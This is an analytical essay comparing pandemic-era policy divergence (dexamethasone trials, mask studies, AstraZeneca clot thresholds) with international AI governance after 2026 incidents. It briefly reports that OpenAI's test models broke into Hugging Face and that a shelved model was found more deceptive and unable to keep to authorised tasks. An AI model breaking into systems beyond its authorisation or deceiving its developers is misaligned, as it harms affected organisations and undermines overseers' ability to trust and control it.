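Many people who work on AI policy expect a serious incident to bring about the international agreement that years of summits have not. Chatham House, a London policy institute, discussed the idea in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach. The argument is roughly that before a disaster, a government can doubt the risk and put off the burdens of a joint rule. A visible disaster makes that doubt harder to sustain and brings the subject to leaders' attention, so they finally listen to officials who drafted an agreement years ago.

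Chernobyl is the best example. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow the following June.

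Such examples are a biased sample, because people who look for the origins of treaties tend to find the shocks that led to one. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, frightened the public but released little radiation. Governments settled for voluntary guidelines on reporting, and made notification binding only after Chernobyl. The 2026 incidents look more like Three Mile Island, since they alarmed experts but did little known damage. Even Chernobyl led mainly to agreements on notification and mutual help, and a convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994.

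COVID-19 was a far larger shock than any of these AI incidents, and in its first year it led governments to diverge. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the first cases.

Events after July 2026 partly support the claim. The Call's signatories cite the incidents as a reason for acting, and Britain, France and Japan went from not signing to signing within seven weeks. But the demands were not new. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) records that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of the main AI developers, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Neither the Call nor the Paris text contains any red lines.

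A longer list of countries had made similar promises two years before the incidents. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe AI risk, and to have their safety institutes share test data and develop compatible testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. They included the United States, the most important country, as well as Britain, France, Japan and India. Diplomats put the lists together differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to see a surge of cooperation caused by the incidents.

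Some may argue that it is too early to judge governments' response, since early December is only four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. Even the Chernobyl convention, which was unusually quick, took five months, and the states that adopted it had draft guidelines to start from. Governments have less to build on for AI, and the British presidency of the G20 has a year to run.

Those who think countries are repeating 2020 can point to how widely governments' positions differ. The two countries that make most frontier models have joined neither statement, and each signatory can interpret its promises as it likes. There is little evidence of the most important kinds of coordination. No government has publicly agreed with another on a trigger for action, and none is known to have changed a rule because it was harming a neighbour.

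However, the second reading is wrong about 2020 in one respect, because countries' rules were similar at first and diverged later. In 2026, governments have talked a great deal and signed similar statements, but only the developers are known to have stopped anything because of the incidents. If the pandemic is a guide, the harder test will come when governments have to turn those statements into rules that require sacrifices from them. The standards that Britain intends to bring to Miami will be the first such test.

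## What the shared data settled and what they left open

Shared information did not lead governments to settle on the same policies in either 2020 or 2026. In the pandemic, how far shared data could help governments agree depended on the question they were asking.

### Same figures, different meanings

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in the second week of January 2020, so laboratories abroad could design tests without a sample of the virus. By the end of the month Johns Hopkins University was posting every country's confirmed cases on a public dashboard. Later in the year, researchers often released trial results before peer review. Unlike the genome, counts of cases and deaths did not mean the same thing in every country.

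Belgium counted care-home residents who had probably died of COVID-19 but had not been tested, while the neighbouring Netherlands counted only confirmed cases. England at first counted anyone who died after a positive test, even months later. In August 2020 the UK limited its count to deaths within 28 days of a test, and the official total fell by more than 5,000.

Case counts were even harder to interpret because they leave out infections among people who never took a test. Suppose a country has tested 1% of its people, and a fifth of those tests were positive. If nobody else has the virus, 0.2% of the population is infected. If untested people are infected as often as tested ones, the figure is 20%. Officials mostly tested people with symptoms or a known contact, so the true figure lies between the two, but case counts can't show where.

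The economist Charles Manski and a colleague applied this reasoning to real data, also allowing for swab tests that miss infections. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports that the share of people in Illinois who had caught the virus by 24 April 2020 could have been anything from 0.4% to 52.5%. For Italy the range was 0.6% to 47.1%, and the share of infected Italians who died was between 0.1% and 7.7%. Researchers who assumed more got narrower ranges, but their results differed because their assumptions did. Testing a random sample of the population removes most of this uncertainty, but Britain began such a survey only at the end of April.

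### A question that one trial could answer

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system. In early 2020 doctors did not know whether it would help or harm COVID-19 patients. The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial began enrolling patients on 19 March and ran in more than 175 British hospitals. It randomly assigned 2,104 patients to receive dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to receive usual care alone. Because the groups differed only by chance in age, illness and everything else, a large gap in deaths could be attributed to the drug.

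The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) gives the first results, including a rate ratio of 0.65, which means 65 deaths with the drug for every 100 without it.

| Patient's condition on entering the trial | Deaths within 28 days, usual care | Rate ratio with dexamethasone (95% confidence interval) | Patients treated per death prevented |
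|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41% | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.88) | About 8 |
| On oxygen only | 25% | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) | About 25 |
| Neither | 13% | 1.22 (0.86 to 1.75) | No benefit |

*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* cites almost the same final ratios, 0.64 for patients on a ventilator and 0.82 for those on oxygen. Across all patients, deaths fell from 25.7% to 22.9%. The team announced its results on 16 June, less than three months after the first patient joined, and in September the WHO recommended steroids for severe cases. On 5 June, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, the same investigators had reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug some politicians were promoting, did not work.

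Doctors and patients in RECOVERY knew who was receiving the drug, though that matters less when the outcome is death. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomized trials found no difference in deaths, and that the favourable pooled result depends heavily on RECOVERY. But small trials can easily miss a difference of three percentage points, which is why a trial of thousands was so useful.

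A steroid tablet is also an unusually good subject for shared evidence, because it acts on the body in much the same way in different countries and its effect on one patient does not depend on what other people do.

### Masks, schools and lockdowns

Governments had far less trial evidence for non-pharmaceutical interventions than for drugs. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* reports more than 2,500 registered trials of COVID-19 drugs, but no more than ten randomized trials of masks and only one of closing or reopening schools.

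Britain, which ran the RECOVERY trial, did little better at testing its own rules. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce COVID-19 transmission in the UK* (Duval, Evans and colleagues, 2024) found 151 studies of the measures the country used. A hundred were modelling studies and two were randomized trials, both of ways to find and isolate infected people. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025) then judged the quality of 97 studies. The best evidence, of moderate certainty, favoured letting the contacts of a case leave quarantine after testing. Low-certainty evidence suggested that lockdown and school measures helped. For everything else, the certainty was very low or the results were inconclusive.

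Low certainty means that the studies cannot separate a lockdown's effect from everything that happened alongside it, not that lockdowns failed. Governments imposed several measures at once, and people changed their behaviour before and after each order. Trials would also have been hard to run, and perhaps unethical, since a government would have had to leave randomly chosen towns open while the virus spread.

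Observational studies were a poor substitute for randomized trials. One study that Ashcroft and colleagues reviewed found that mask wearers had about a fifth the odds of infection of people who never wore one. Another found that the odds of a positive case were twice as high in primary schools where staff wore masks, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.87 to 5.05, which is consistent with no difference. People who wear masks may be more careful in other ways, and schools may adopt masks because they already have cases.

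The largest attempt to get better evidence on masks took place in rural Bangladesh. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, randomized 600 villages, with 342,183 adults, in matched pairs. One village in each pair received free masks, reminders in mosques and markets, and encouragement from local leaders for eight weeks. Observers found that 42.3% of people in these villages covered their mouths and noses, compared with 13.3% in the comparison villages.

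The researchers tested for antibodies in blood from people who reported symptoms and agreed to give a sample. In the comparison villages, 0.76% of adults had both symptoms and antibodies, versus 0.68% in the mask villages. The adjusted reduction was about 9%, with an interval from no effect to 18%. Surgical masks reduced these infections by about 11%. For cloth masks, the estimated reduction was 6%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 22% reduction to a 10% increase. Only 40% of people with symptoms gave blood, so the true infection rates were probably much higher in both groups.

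The WHO declined to recommend masks until June 2020, partly because no community trial had shown a benefit and partly because masks might make people careless. Abaluck and colleagues also tested the second concern, and in their trial the share of people keeping their distance rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. But the trial measured the effect of a campaign that persuaded about three in ten people to change their behaviour, so it doesn't show what a law would achieve in a city where most people comply.

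The main review of such trials, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023), comes from Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. It covers 78 trials, only six of them run during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pooling nine trials, it estimates that wearing masks in the community multiplied the risk of flu-like or COVID-like illness by 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.09. The Bangladeshi result lies well inside that interval. Commentators took the review as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied in *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023) that the results were inconclusive. She said the review had examined efforts to promote mask-wearing, and that many participants did not wear the masks. The review also found no randomized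 trial of screening travellers at borders, although governments around the world were doing it.

An official who wanted masks in April 2020 and one who did not could both cite the lack of trials. American health officials recommended masks two months before the WHO did. Most governments had decided on masks long before the Bangladeshi results appeared in a journal in January 2022.

### Whose knowledge counts

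Even good evidence has little effect if people don't accept the body presenting it, and countries differ in which bodies they accept. *A Stress Test for Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) describes a comparison of 16 countries, plus two more affiliated countries, by Sheila Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner, who study the role of science in politics. They sorted countries by how well each handled health, the economy and politics together in the first year of the pandemic.

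- In control countries, such as Taiwan, the government achieved a coherent response and had most of the situation in hand.
- In consensus countries, such as Germany, people broadly agreed on what to do, though at a high economic cost.
- In chaos countries, such as the United States, politicians and the public fought over both the aims and the measures. Devex's *Consensus or chaos?* adds Brazil, India, Italy and the UK to this group.

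Jasanoff and Hilgartner explain the differences by what they call civic epistemology, a society's established ways of debating public knowledge and deciding which claims to accept. Dutch and Swedish citizens expected to judge for themselves whether a rule made sense, so the Dutch prime minister offered his country an "intelligent lockdown" that relied on people's understanding. In Singapore and China, the public went on trusting the government as long as it seemed to keep infections down and the economy running. In the United States, experts who relied on the authority of science alone could not overcome the country's political divisions. Hilgartner rejects the common explanation that people distrust health advice because they don't understand science.

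The three labels describe countries better than they explain their results. The study labeled a country "chaos" partly because its politics were in conflict, so the label cannot show that conflict caused its bad results. The ranking also captured only one moment. By April 2021, Germany was vaccinating more slowly than the United States, and infections were surging in India after a calm period. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that more data alone would have produced agreement. A government that receives a foreign study must still convince its own public, and arguments that persuade the Dutch may not persuade Americans.

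### Learning from different choices

If nobody knows which policy is best, there is a case for trying several. A country can put some regions under one policy and some under another, much as an investor spreads money across shares, then shift towards whichever works better. Manski calls this adaptive diversification.

A made-up example shows why splitting regions between suppression and mitigation limits the damage. Suppose suppressing the virus yields 6 more units of welfare per region than mitigating it if the epidemiologists' models are right, and 4 fewer if they are wrong. Compared with the better policy, a country that suppresses everywhere risks losing 4 units per region, and one that mitigates everywhere risks losing 6. If 60% of regions suppress and 40% mitigate, the average loss is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 when the models are right and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 when they are wrong. Decision theorists call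 this split the minimax-regret choice because every other split has a larger worst-case loss.

Manski quotes Louis Brandeis, the American judge who in 1932 praised states for trying experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Learning in this way therefore first requires that one place's choice does little harm elsewhere. The calculation above also fails without this condition, since it simply averages the regions' losses. The argument also implies two more conditions. Places must measure results in the same way, or nobody can tell which policy did better. And the harm from a bad choice must be small enough, or easy enough to undo, for the place that made it to adopt the better policy afterwards.

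COVID-19 met these conditions poorly. Travellers carried the virus out of places with loose rules, counts were not comparable, and a government could change its rules within weeks but could not undo deaths. Manski also notes that American states chose their own policies rather than being assigned them at random, so a state that reopened early may have done so because it had few cases.

It is easier with AI than with COVID-19 to tell which policies countries can usefully test for themselves. They can try different rules on matters such as chatbots in schools or labels on generated images, compare the results and change course. But they cannot usefully experiment with how tightly developers contain their strongest models. A failure there can reach other countries at once, as when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, and the worst failures might leave no one able to adopt the policy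 that worked best.

### Two shared assessments of AI

Governments have set up two bodies to give them a common account of the evidence on AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to its second and latest edition. This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI abilities, leaving out topics such as bias and copyright that the first edition covered. It lists China among the governments that nominated advisers, but not the United States, although many American researchers took part.

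The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include two from the United States and two from China. The panel must assess the evidence regularly and record disagreements without telling governments what to do. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. A fuller report is due before the next conference, in New York in May 2027. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines, so agreement between the two reports is not entirely independent confirmation.

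Governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, but not those of its AI panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a climate assessment takes six to seven years, while the AI panel reports every year. Tony Oweke, who wrote the analysis and had represented 134 developing countries at the UN talks on AI, recounts that those countries wanted governments to have some guiding role, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted the panel free of pressure from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Countries had again disagreed about whose knowledge should count, this time before the panel had written anything.

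A common report has not yet led to common policy. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, a Center on International Cooperation post of 12 November 2026, quotes the chairs of the Geneva conference, who found that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

### The evidence dilemma

Health ministers faced a version of the evidence dilemma in March 2020, when they risked either acting too early or waiting too long. They responded by acting on weak evidence while gathering better evidence as fast as possible. Getting better evidence on dexamethasone took three months.

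Evidence about AI goes out of date as researchers collect it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of some software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, their length grows three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports. Tests also become less useful as the best models score almost perfectly on more of them. OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face three weeks after the panel published its preliminary report. The panel has begun to issue shorter briefs between reports, with less scientific review.

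Some of these problems also arose in the pandemic, when new variants made older studies less useful. The larger difference is who holds the evidence. A health ministry could run a trial in its own hospitals, but the panel points out that AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds at which they hold back a model, and no outside body verifies those thresholds.

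Outsiders can test a model once the public can use it, and can study it more closely if the developer publishes its weights. But one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Promising methods for detecting whether a model is being honest need access to its internal workings, which only the developer can grant for a closed model. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and its remedies include incident reports and monitoring after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers in many countries agree on, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate such evidence.

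Incomplete evidence is a cause of divergence on AI too, and the evidence will probably stay incomplete for longer than it did in the pandemic. Shared assessment can help, but only if independent evaluators can run comparable tests on the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and publish the results. Then they could settle narrow questions, such as whether a given model can break into a well-defended network, about as quickly as the RECOVERY trial settled whether dexamethasone worked. Broad questions, such as how a society full of AI agents will fare, seem more like the questions about lockdowns, and governments will have to decide them on evidence that reasonable people can interpret differently.

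## Why the same risk estimate led to different decisions

Two governments can accept the same estimate of a risk and still make different decisions, because each must also weigh the drawbacks of a measure and decide how to handle uncertainty in the estimate. In the spring of 2021, for example, European governments had the same reports of blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Britain steered people under 30, and later those under 40, toward other vaccines. France limited AstraZeneca to people 55 and older and Germany to people 60 and older, while Denmark stopped using it altogether.

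### When a risk is worth acting on

The simplest rule compares what a measure should save with what it costs. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L the loss if it happens, e the share of that loss the measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure, in the same units as L. A government should act if

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by eL gives the action threshold p* = C/(eL), the estimated risk at which the measure becomes worth its cost.

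Suppose a measure would avert 50 units of loss if the harm occurred (eL = 50), and countries A and B both put the probability of that harm, p, at 0.05. The expected saving is 2.5 in each country. In A the measure costs 2, so the threshold for acting is 2/50 = 0.04 and A acts. In B it costs 4, so the threshold is 4/50 = 0.08 and B does not act, though neither country has misread the evidence.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0.01 and 0.2. B could go by its best guess of 0.05 and still do nothing. Or it could use the minimax-regret rule, introduced in the discussion of regional experiments, and choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. If B acts and p turns out to be 0.01, it has spent 4 to save 0.5, a regret of 3.5. If B waits and p turns out to be 0.2, it has lost 10 to avoid a cost of 4, a regret of 6. So under this rule B acts, even though its costs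 and evidence are the same.

Minimax regret uses only the two ends of the range, which is its weakness. If the highest credible estimate were 0.14 instead of 0.2, the regret from waiting would fall to 3 and B would wait. Publishing or retracting a single alarming study can therefore reverse the decision.

### The clot reports

The EU began using the vaccine, sold as Vaxzevria, in February 2021. In March, doctors in several countries reported a rare and dangerous combination of blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, in people who had just been vaccinated. Denmark paused use of the vaccine on 11 March. The Danish Health Authority (2021) cited a precautionary principle and said it was too early to tell whether the vaccine was the cause. More than a dozen European countries paused soon afterwards.

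By 4 April the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, had received 169 reports of clots in veins in the brain and 53 of clots in veins in the abdomen, from about 34 million vaccinations. Doctors may not report every case, so these reports give only a rough rate.

Danish and Norwegian researchers had better data, because their national registers link each vaccination to hospital records. *COVID-19 Pathogenesis* summarises their study of 281,264 vaccinated people. They found 59 clots in veins, compared with 30 expected from the general population's rate. Clots in the brain's veins were about 20 times as common as expected (confidence interval 8 to 42), at a rate of 2.5 per 100,000, or about seven people. The researchers also expected 44 deaths in the vaccinated group but found 15, which suggests these people were healthier than average and the true excess of clots may be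 somewhat larger.

Estimates of the risk varied with who was vaccinated. A later study of 46 million adults in England found one to three extra cases of clots in the brain's veins per million people vaccinated (NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre, *New study of 46 million adults in England confirms blood clot risk*). Britain had given the vaccine to many older people, while Denmark had given it mainly to health and care workers under 65.

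### What the European regulator decided

On 23 April the EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* put the risk of these clots at about 1 in 100,000 and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks in adults of all ages. It compared the clots with the hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and deaths the vaccine would prevent over four months, for each age group and at three monthly infection rates: 55 cases per 100,000 people (the EU's rate in September 2020), 401 (March 2021) and 886 (January 2021). The benefits grew with age and with the infection rate. The risk of clots was generally lower in older people. It was 1.9 per 100,000 for people in their twenties, 1.1 for those in their fifties and 0.4 for those over 80.

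The agency also tested how much its answer depended on missing data by doing the calculation once with the reported number of clots and once with a higher number that allowed for unreported cases (EMA, *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use*, 2021).

Regulators approve a medicine if a person who may be exposed to the disease is better off with it than without it. But a health ministry with three or four vaccines has to decide whether to give a person one vaccine now or a different one a few weeks later. The EMA recognised this difference and left national authorities to consider the state of their epidemics and their supply of other vaccines.

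### The break-even infection rate

The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge published the clearest version of the calculation for Britain in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). It compared the number of clots expected for every 100,000 people vaccinated with the number of intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks.

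For people in their twenties, the charts give 1.1 clots from the injection, whatever the infection rate. They give 0.8 prevented admissions when 2 people in 10,000 catch the virus each day, 2.2 when 6 do, and 6.9 when 20 do. If prevented admissions rise steadily between the first two rates, they reach 1.1 at about 3 infections per 10,000 people a day, where benefit equals harm. At that rate, about 3.4% of people would catch the virus in 16 weeks, which is the p* of the formula.

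The same calculation for the other age groups gives much lower thresholds.

| Age | Clots per 100,000 vaccinated | Intensive-care admissions prevented at 2 infections per 10,000 a day | Break-even rate (infections per 10,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | about 3 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | about 0.6 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | about 0.2 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | about 0.08 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | about 0.03 |

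These break-even rates are rough. The Winton Centre points out that the charts leave out ordinary hospital stays, long COVID and the protection of other people. Including these would lower the break-even rate. The charts also stop at 16 weeks, although protection lasts longer. Using the EMA's higher clot rate, 1.9 per 100,000 for people in their twenties, would raise the break-even rate from 3 to about 5 infections per 10,000 a day.

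### Four countries and one set of data

Britain's decisions fit these numbers closely. In March about 2 people in 10,000 were catching the virus each day, below the break-even rate for people in their twenties and well above it for everyone older. On 7 April the government's vaccine advisers, the JCVI (2021), said that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine. By the end of April infections had fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). That was the break-even rate for people in their thirties on the April charts. Clot reports had risen from 79 to 242, partly because more people had been vaccinated and partly because reports arrived late. On 7 May the committee extended its advice to healthy adults under 40, provided that a different vaccine was available without substantial delay (Medical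 Xpress, 2021).

The British charts don't explain the limits that France and Germany set in March. France was then confirming roughly 6 cases per 10,000 people a day, enough to favour the vaccine even for people in their twenties, yet it reserved the vaccine for those aged 55 and over. The limit made more sense while doses were scarce. Every dose France kept from a 30-year-old could go to a 60-year-old, who had far more to gain, so France lost very little by setting the limit.

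Limiting Vaxzevria to people aged 55 and over gave up more of its benefit once most older people had been vaccinated. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* modelled three policies for France between 8 May and 1 September 2021. The researchers expected 38,100 hospital admissions if all adults could have the vaccine, 42,400 with the limit at 55, and 45,900 if France stopped using it. The limit therefore gave up more than half of the admissions the vaccine could still prevent. Among people aged 55 and over, the vaccine would prevent 355 COVID-19 deaths and cause three deaths from clots, but in the youngest groups clots would kill more people than the vaccine saved. An official who wanted to minimise hospital admissions would have dropped the limit, while one who refused to vaccinate any group for which the risks outweighed the benefits would have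 kept it.

On 14 April, Denmark became the first EU country to drop the vaccine (Buttler and Wienberg, 2021, *Denmark Becomes First in EU to Drop AstraZeneca Vaccine*). Its choice looks hardest to defend on the British charts, because it had about 75 confirmed cases per 100,000 people a week, or roughly 1 per 10,000 a day. That was more than ten times the break-even rate for people in their fifties. The British figures also count undetected infections, so Denmark's true rate was even higher.

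The reasoning is in the Danish Health Authority's *Vedr. fortsat udrulning af COVID-19 vaccine i Danmark uden Vaxzevria* (2021), a memorandum dated the day before. Without Vaxzevria, Denmark could still offer everyone a first dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine with a delay of only about two weeks. The authority therefore counted only the protection people would lose in those two weeks. It expected the delay to cause less than one extra intensive-care admission among 200,000 people aged 50 to 54, and about one among 200,000 aged 65 to 69. Using the Danish and Norwegian rate of 2.5 per 100,000, it expected five people in each group to develop clots in the brain if they had Vaxzevria. Even with two or three times as much COVID-19, the vaccine's expected risks outweighed its benefits.

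The British charts can be adapted to Danish conditions. With 1 infection per 10,000 people a day, vaccinating 200,000 people in their fifties prevents about 10.5 intensive-care admissions over Britain's 16-week period but only 1.3 over Denmark's two-week period. It causes 0.8 clots at the British rate and 5 at the Danish rate. The clots outnumber the prevented admissions only if one uses both the shorter period and the higher clot rate, as Denmark did.

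Britain and Denmark also disagreed about whether clots were more common in younger people. The JCVI saw signs that they were, though the estimates were very uncertain. The Danish authority followed the EMA, which had not confirmed age as a risk factor, and assumed the same clot rate for everyone. Part of the countries' divergence therefore came from interpreting limited data differently.

But the Danes accepted the EMA's overall judgement that the benefits of the vaccine outweighed its risks. Søren Brostrøm, the head of the Danish Health Authority, said in the authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* that he would not hesitate to use the vaccine in a violent third outbreak with hospitals under pressure. Later that month Denmark lent 55,000 unused doses to the neighbouring German state of Schleswig-Holstein.

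Later studies have not settled which countries were right. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, estimated that every 100,000 doses in Europe prevented 184 intensive-care admissions and 261 deaths up to the end of 2021, and that the benefits outweighed the harm from clots at every age. The EMA funded the study and employs some of the researchers. The study compared giving people the vaccine with giving the same people none, whereas Denmark was comparing it with a different vaccine two weeks later. Another analysis, *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine*, found that for Italians in their twenties the vaccine prevented 0.70 deaths for each one it caused (interval 0.27 to 2.11), so the data could not show whether it prevented more deaths than it caused in that age group.

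### Did the pauses damage confidence?

Critics argued that the March pauses would frighten people away from a vaccine that was saving lives. In the formula, lost confidence is one of the harms of pausing, and it could easily exceed the harm from a few clots.

Confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine fell after the pauses. In a YouGov poll in March 2021, more than half of respondents in Germany, France and Spain said it was unsafe, and in Spain that share had roughly doubled since February. In Britain, which had not paused, most people still said it was safe. But the poll can't separate the effect of the pauses from that of the news about clots that caused them, and Britons may have trusted the vaccine more because it came from Oxford. The Danish authority expected the loss of confidence to last. It warned that if uptake fell to 50%, resuming the vaccine could slow the programme, because people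 would wait for another one.

A government that plays down a side effect can also lose trust. In survey experiments with Danes and Americans, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Public trust was already high in Denmark, so a pause was perhaps less risky there than in most countries. The evidence supports counting lost confidence as a harm of pausing, but it does not show that the pauses did more harm than good.

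### AI thresholds use ability in place of probability

Companies and legislators have also written action thresholds for AI, but most leave out the probability of disaster. Capability thresholds tie safeguards to something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testers can check for that ability before anyone is hurt, but there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate a probability.

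The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

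The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to define risk tiers by what a model can do, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and leave a safety margin. Companies choose the levels themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and to follow their published frameworks. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's. Neither law sets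 the capability level at which a developer must stop.

These documents differ on L. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 300 people would count as a catastrophe under Californian law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. A company and a regulator could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether it mattered.

Cost affects the companies' thresholds mainly through competition. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and that loss is part of C in the formula. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating the steps it would take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

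### The model OpenAI shelved

Capability thresholds do not cover every reason to hold back a model. OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

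The public reasons concerned how the model behaved, not how much it could do. A threshold based on ability alone would have treated two equally capable models the same way, even if only one stayed within its instructions. Testers can use ability to predict harm only if they also measure behaviour, which is harder.

OpenAI was perhaps in a position like Denmark's. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving the version in between meant a delay of weeks rather than the loss of a whole product. A developer with nothing else to sell would have faced a much higher C. OpenAI also applied its own standard, which no other developer or government had to follow.

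### When nobody can estimate the probability

Health authorities at first had only a wide range for the clot rate, but within weeks data from tens of millions of vaccinations had narrowed it to a few cases per 100,000. For the worst outcomes of AI, the closest thing to an estimate is opinion. Country B, whose threshold is 8%, would wait if it used the median answer from the 2023 survey of AI researchers (5%) and act if it used the mean (16.2%).

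Minimax regret helps little here. If L is human extinction, eL is so large that p* is close to zero, and the rule favours almost any measure that might work. A government that followed it consistently would have to accept every costly proposal that someone supported with a frightening estimate. It would also have to consider the opposite catastrophe, such as deaths from diseases that a delayed AI system might have helped cure, and the rule could then favour both acting and waiting. Focusing on extinction also obscures disagreement about e. Nobody knows how much a pause in one country would reduce the danger, and a measure with e near zero is not worth taking however large L is.

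Written capability thresholds are still worth having because they let governments agree beforehand on what they will do if tests find a certain ability, without agreeing on how likely disaster is. But someone has to decide where to set each threshold, and this brings back the disagreements about cost and caution that the thresholds were meant to avoid.

### One country's threshold, another country's risk

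Denmark's decision mostly affected people in Denmark. If its threshold was too cautious, some Danes got their vaccine two weeks late. France could set a different threshold without much effect on Danish hospitals. A country's decision about dangerous AI models also affects people elsewhere, because the harm crosses borders.

Suppose a safeguard costs a government 2 units and would avert a worldwide loss of 50 units, with p at 0.05 as before. The expected saving is 2.5 units, so the safeguard is worth its cost. But if only a quarter of the loss would fall on the government's own people, the expected saving at home is 0.625 units, and a government that counts only that saving will not adopt the safeguard. Its threshold for acting has risen from 0.04 to 0.16, though the evidence and its attitude to risk are the same. The other countries bear three quarters of the expected loss and have no say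 in the decision. If several governments each host a developer, the one with the highest threshold largely determines the risk for the rest, however strict they are.

Different thresholds would therefore lead governments to diverge on AI too. Even with identical test results, governments would disagree because the same decision would affect their countries differently and they respond differently to uncertainty. Where a threshold mainly affects the country that sets it, as with a chatbot in its own schools, that divergence can be as reasonable as Denmark's. For models whose failures cross borders, governments need to agree on a threshold, or at least on a limit that none will exceed.

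## Trust in governments and in other people

Most pandemic rules, such as stay-at-home orders, prevented less harm when fewer people obeyed them, so governments had to guess how far people would cooperate when deciding whether a rule was worth imposing. Researchers have mostly studied this cooperation by looking at how much people trust their governments and each other.

### Four kinds of trust

People can trust political leaders, such as a president or a health minister, and agencies whose staff are not elected, such as a public health institute. They can also trust other citizens, which surveys usually measure by asking whether "most people can be trusted". Governments can trust other governments to report honestly and keep their promises.

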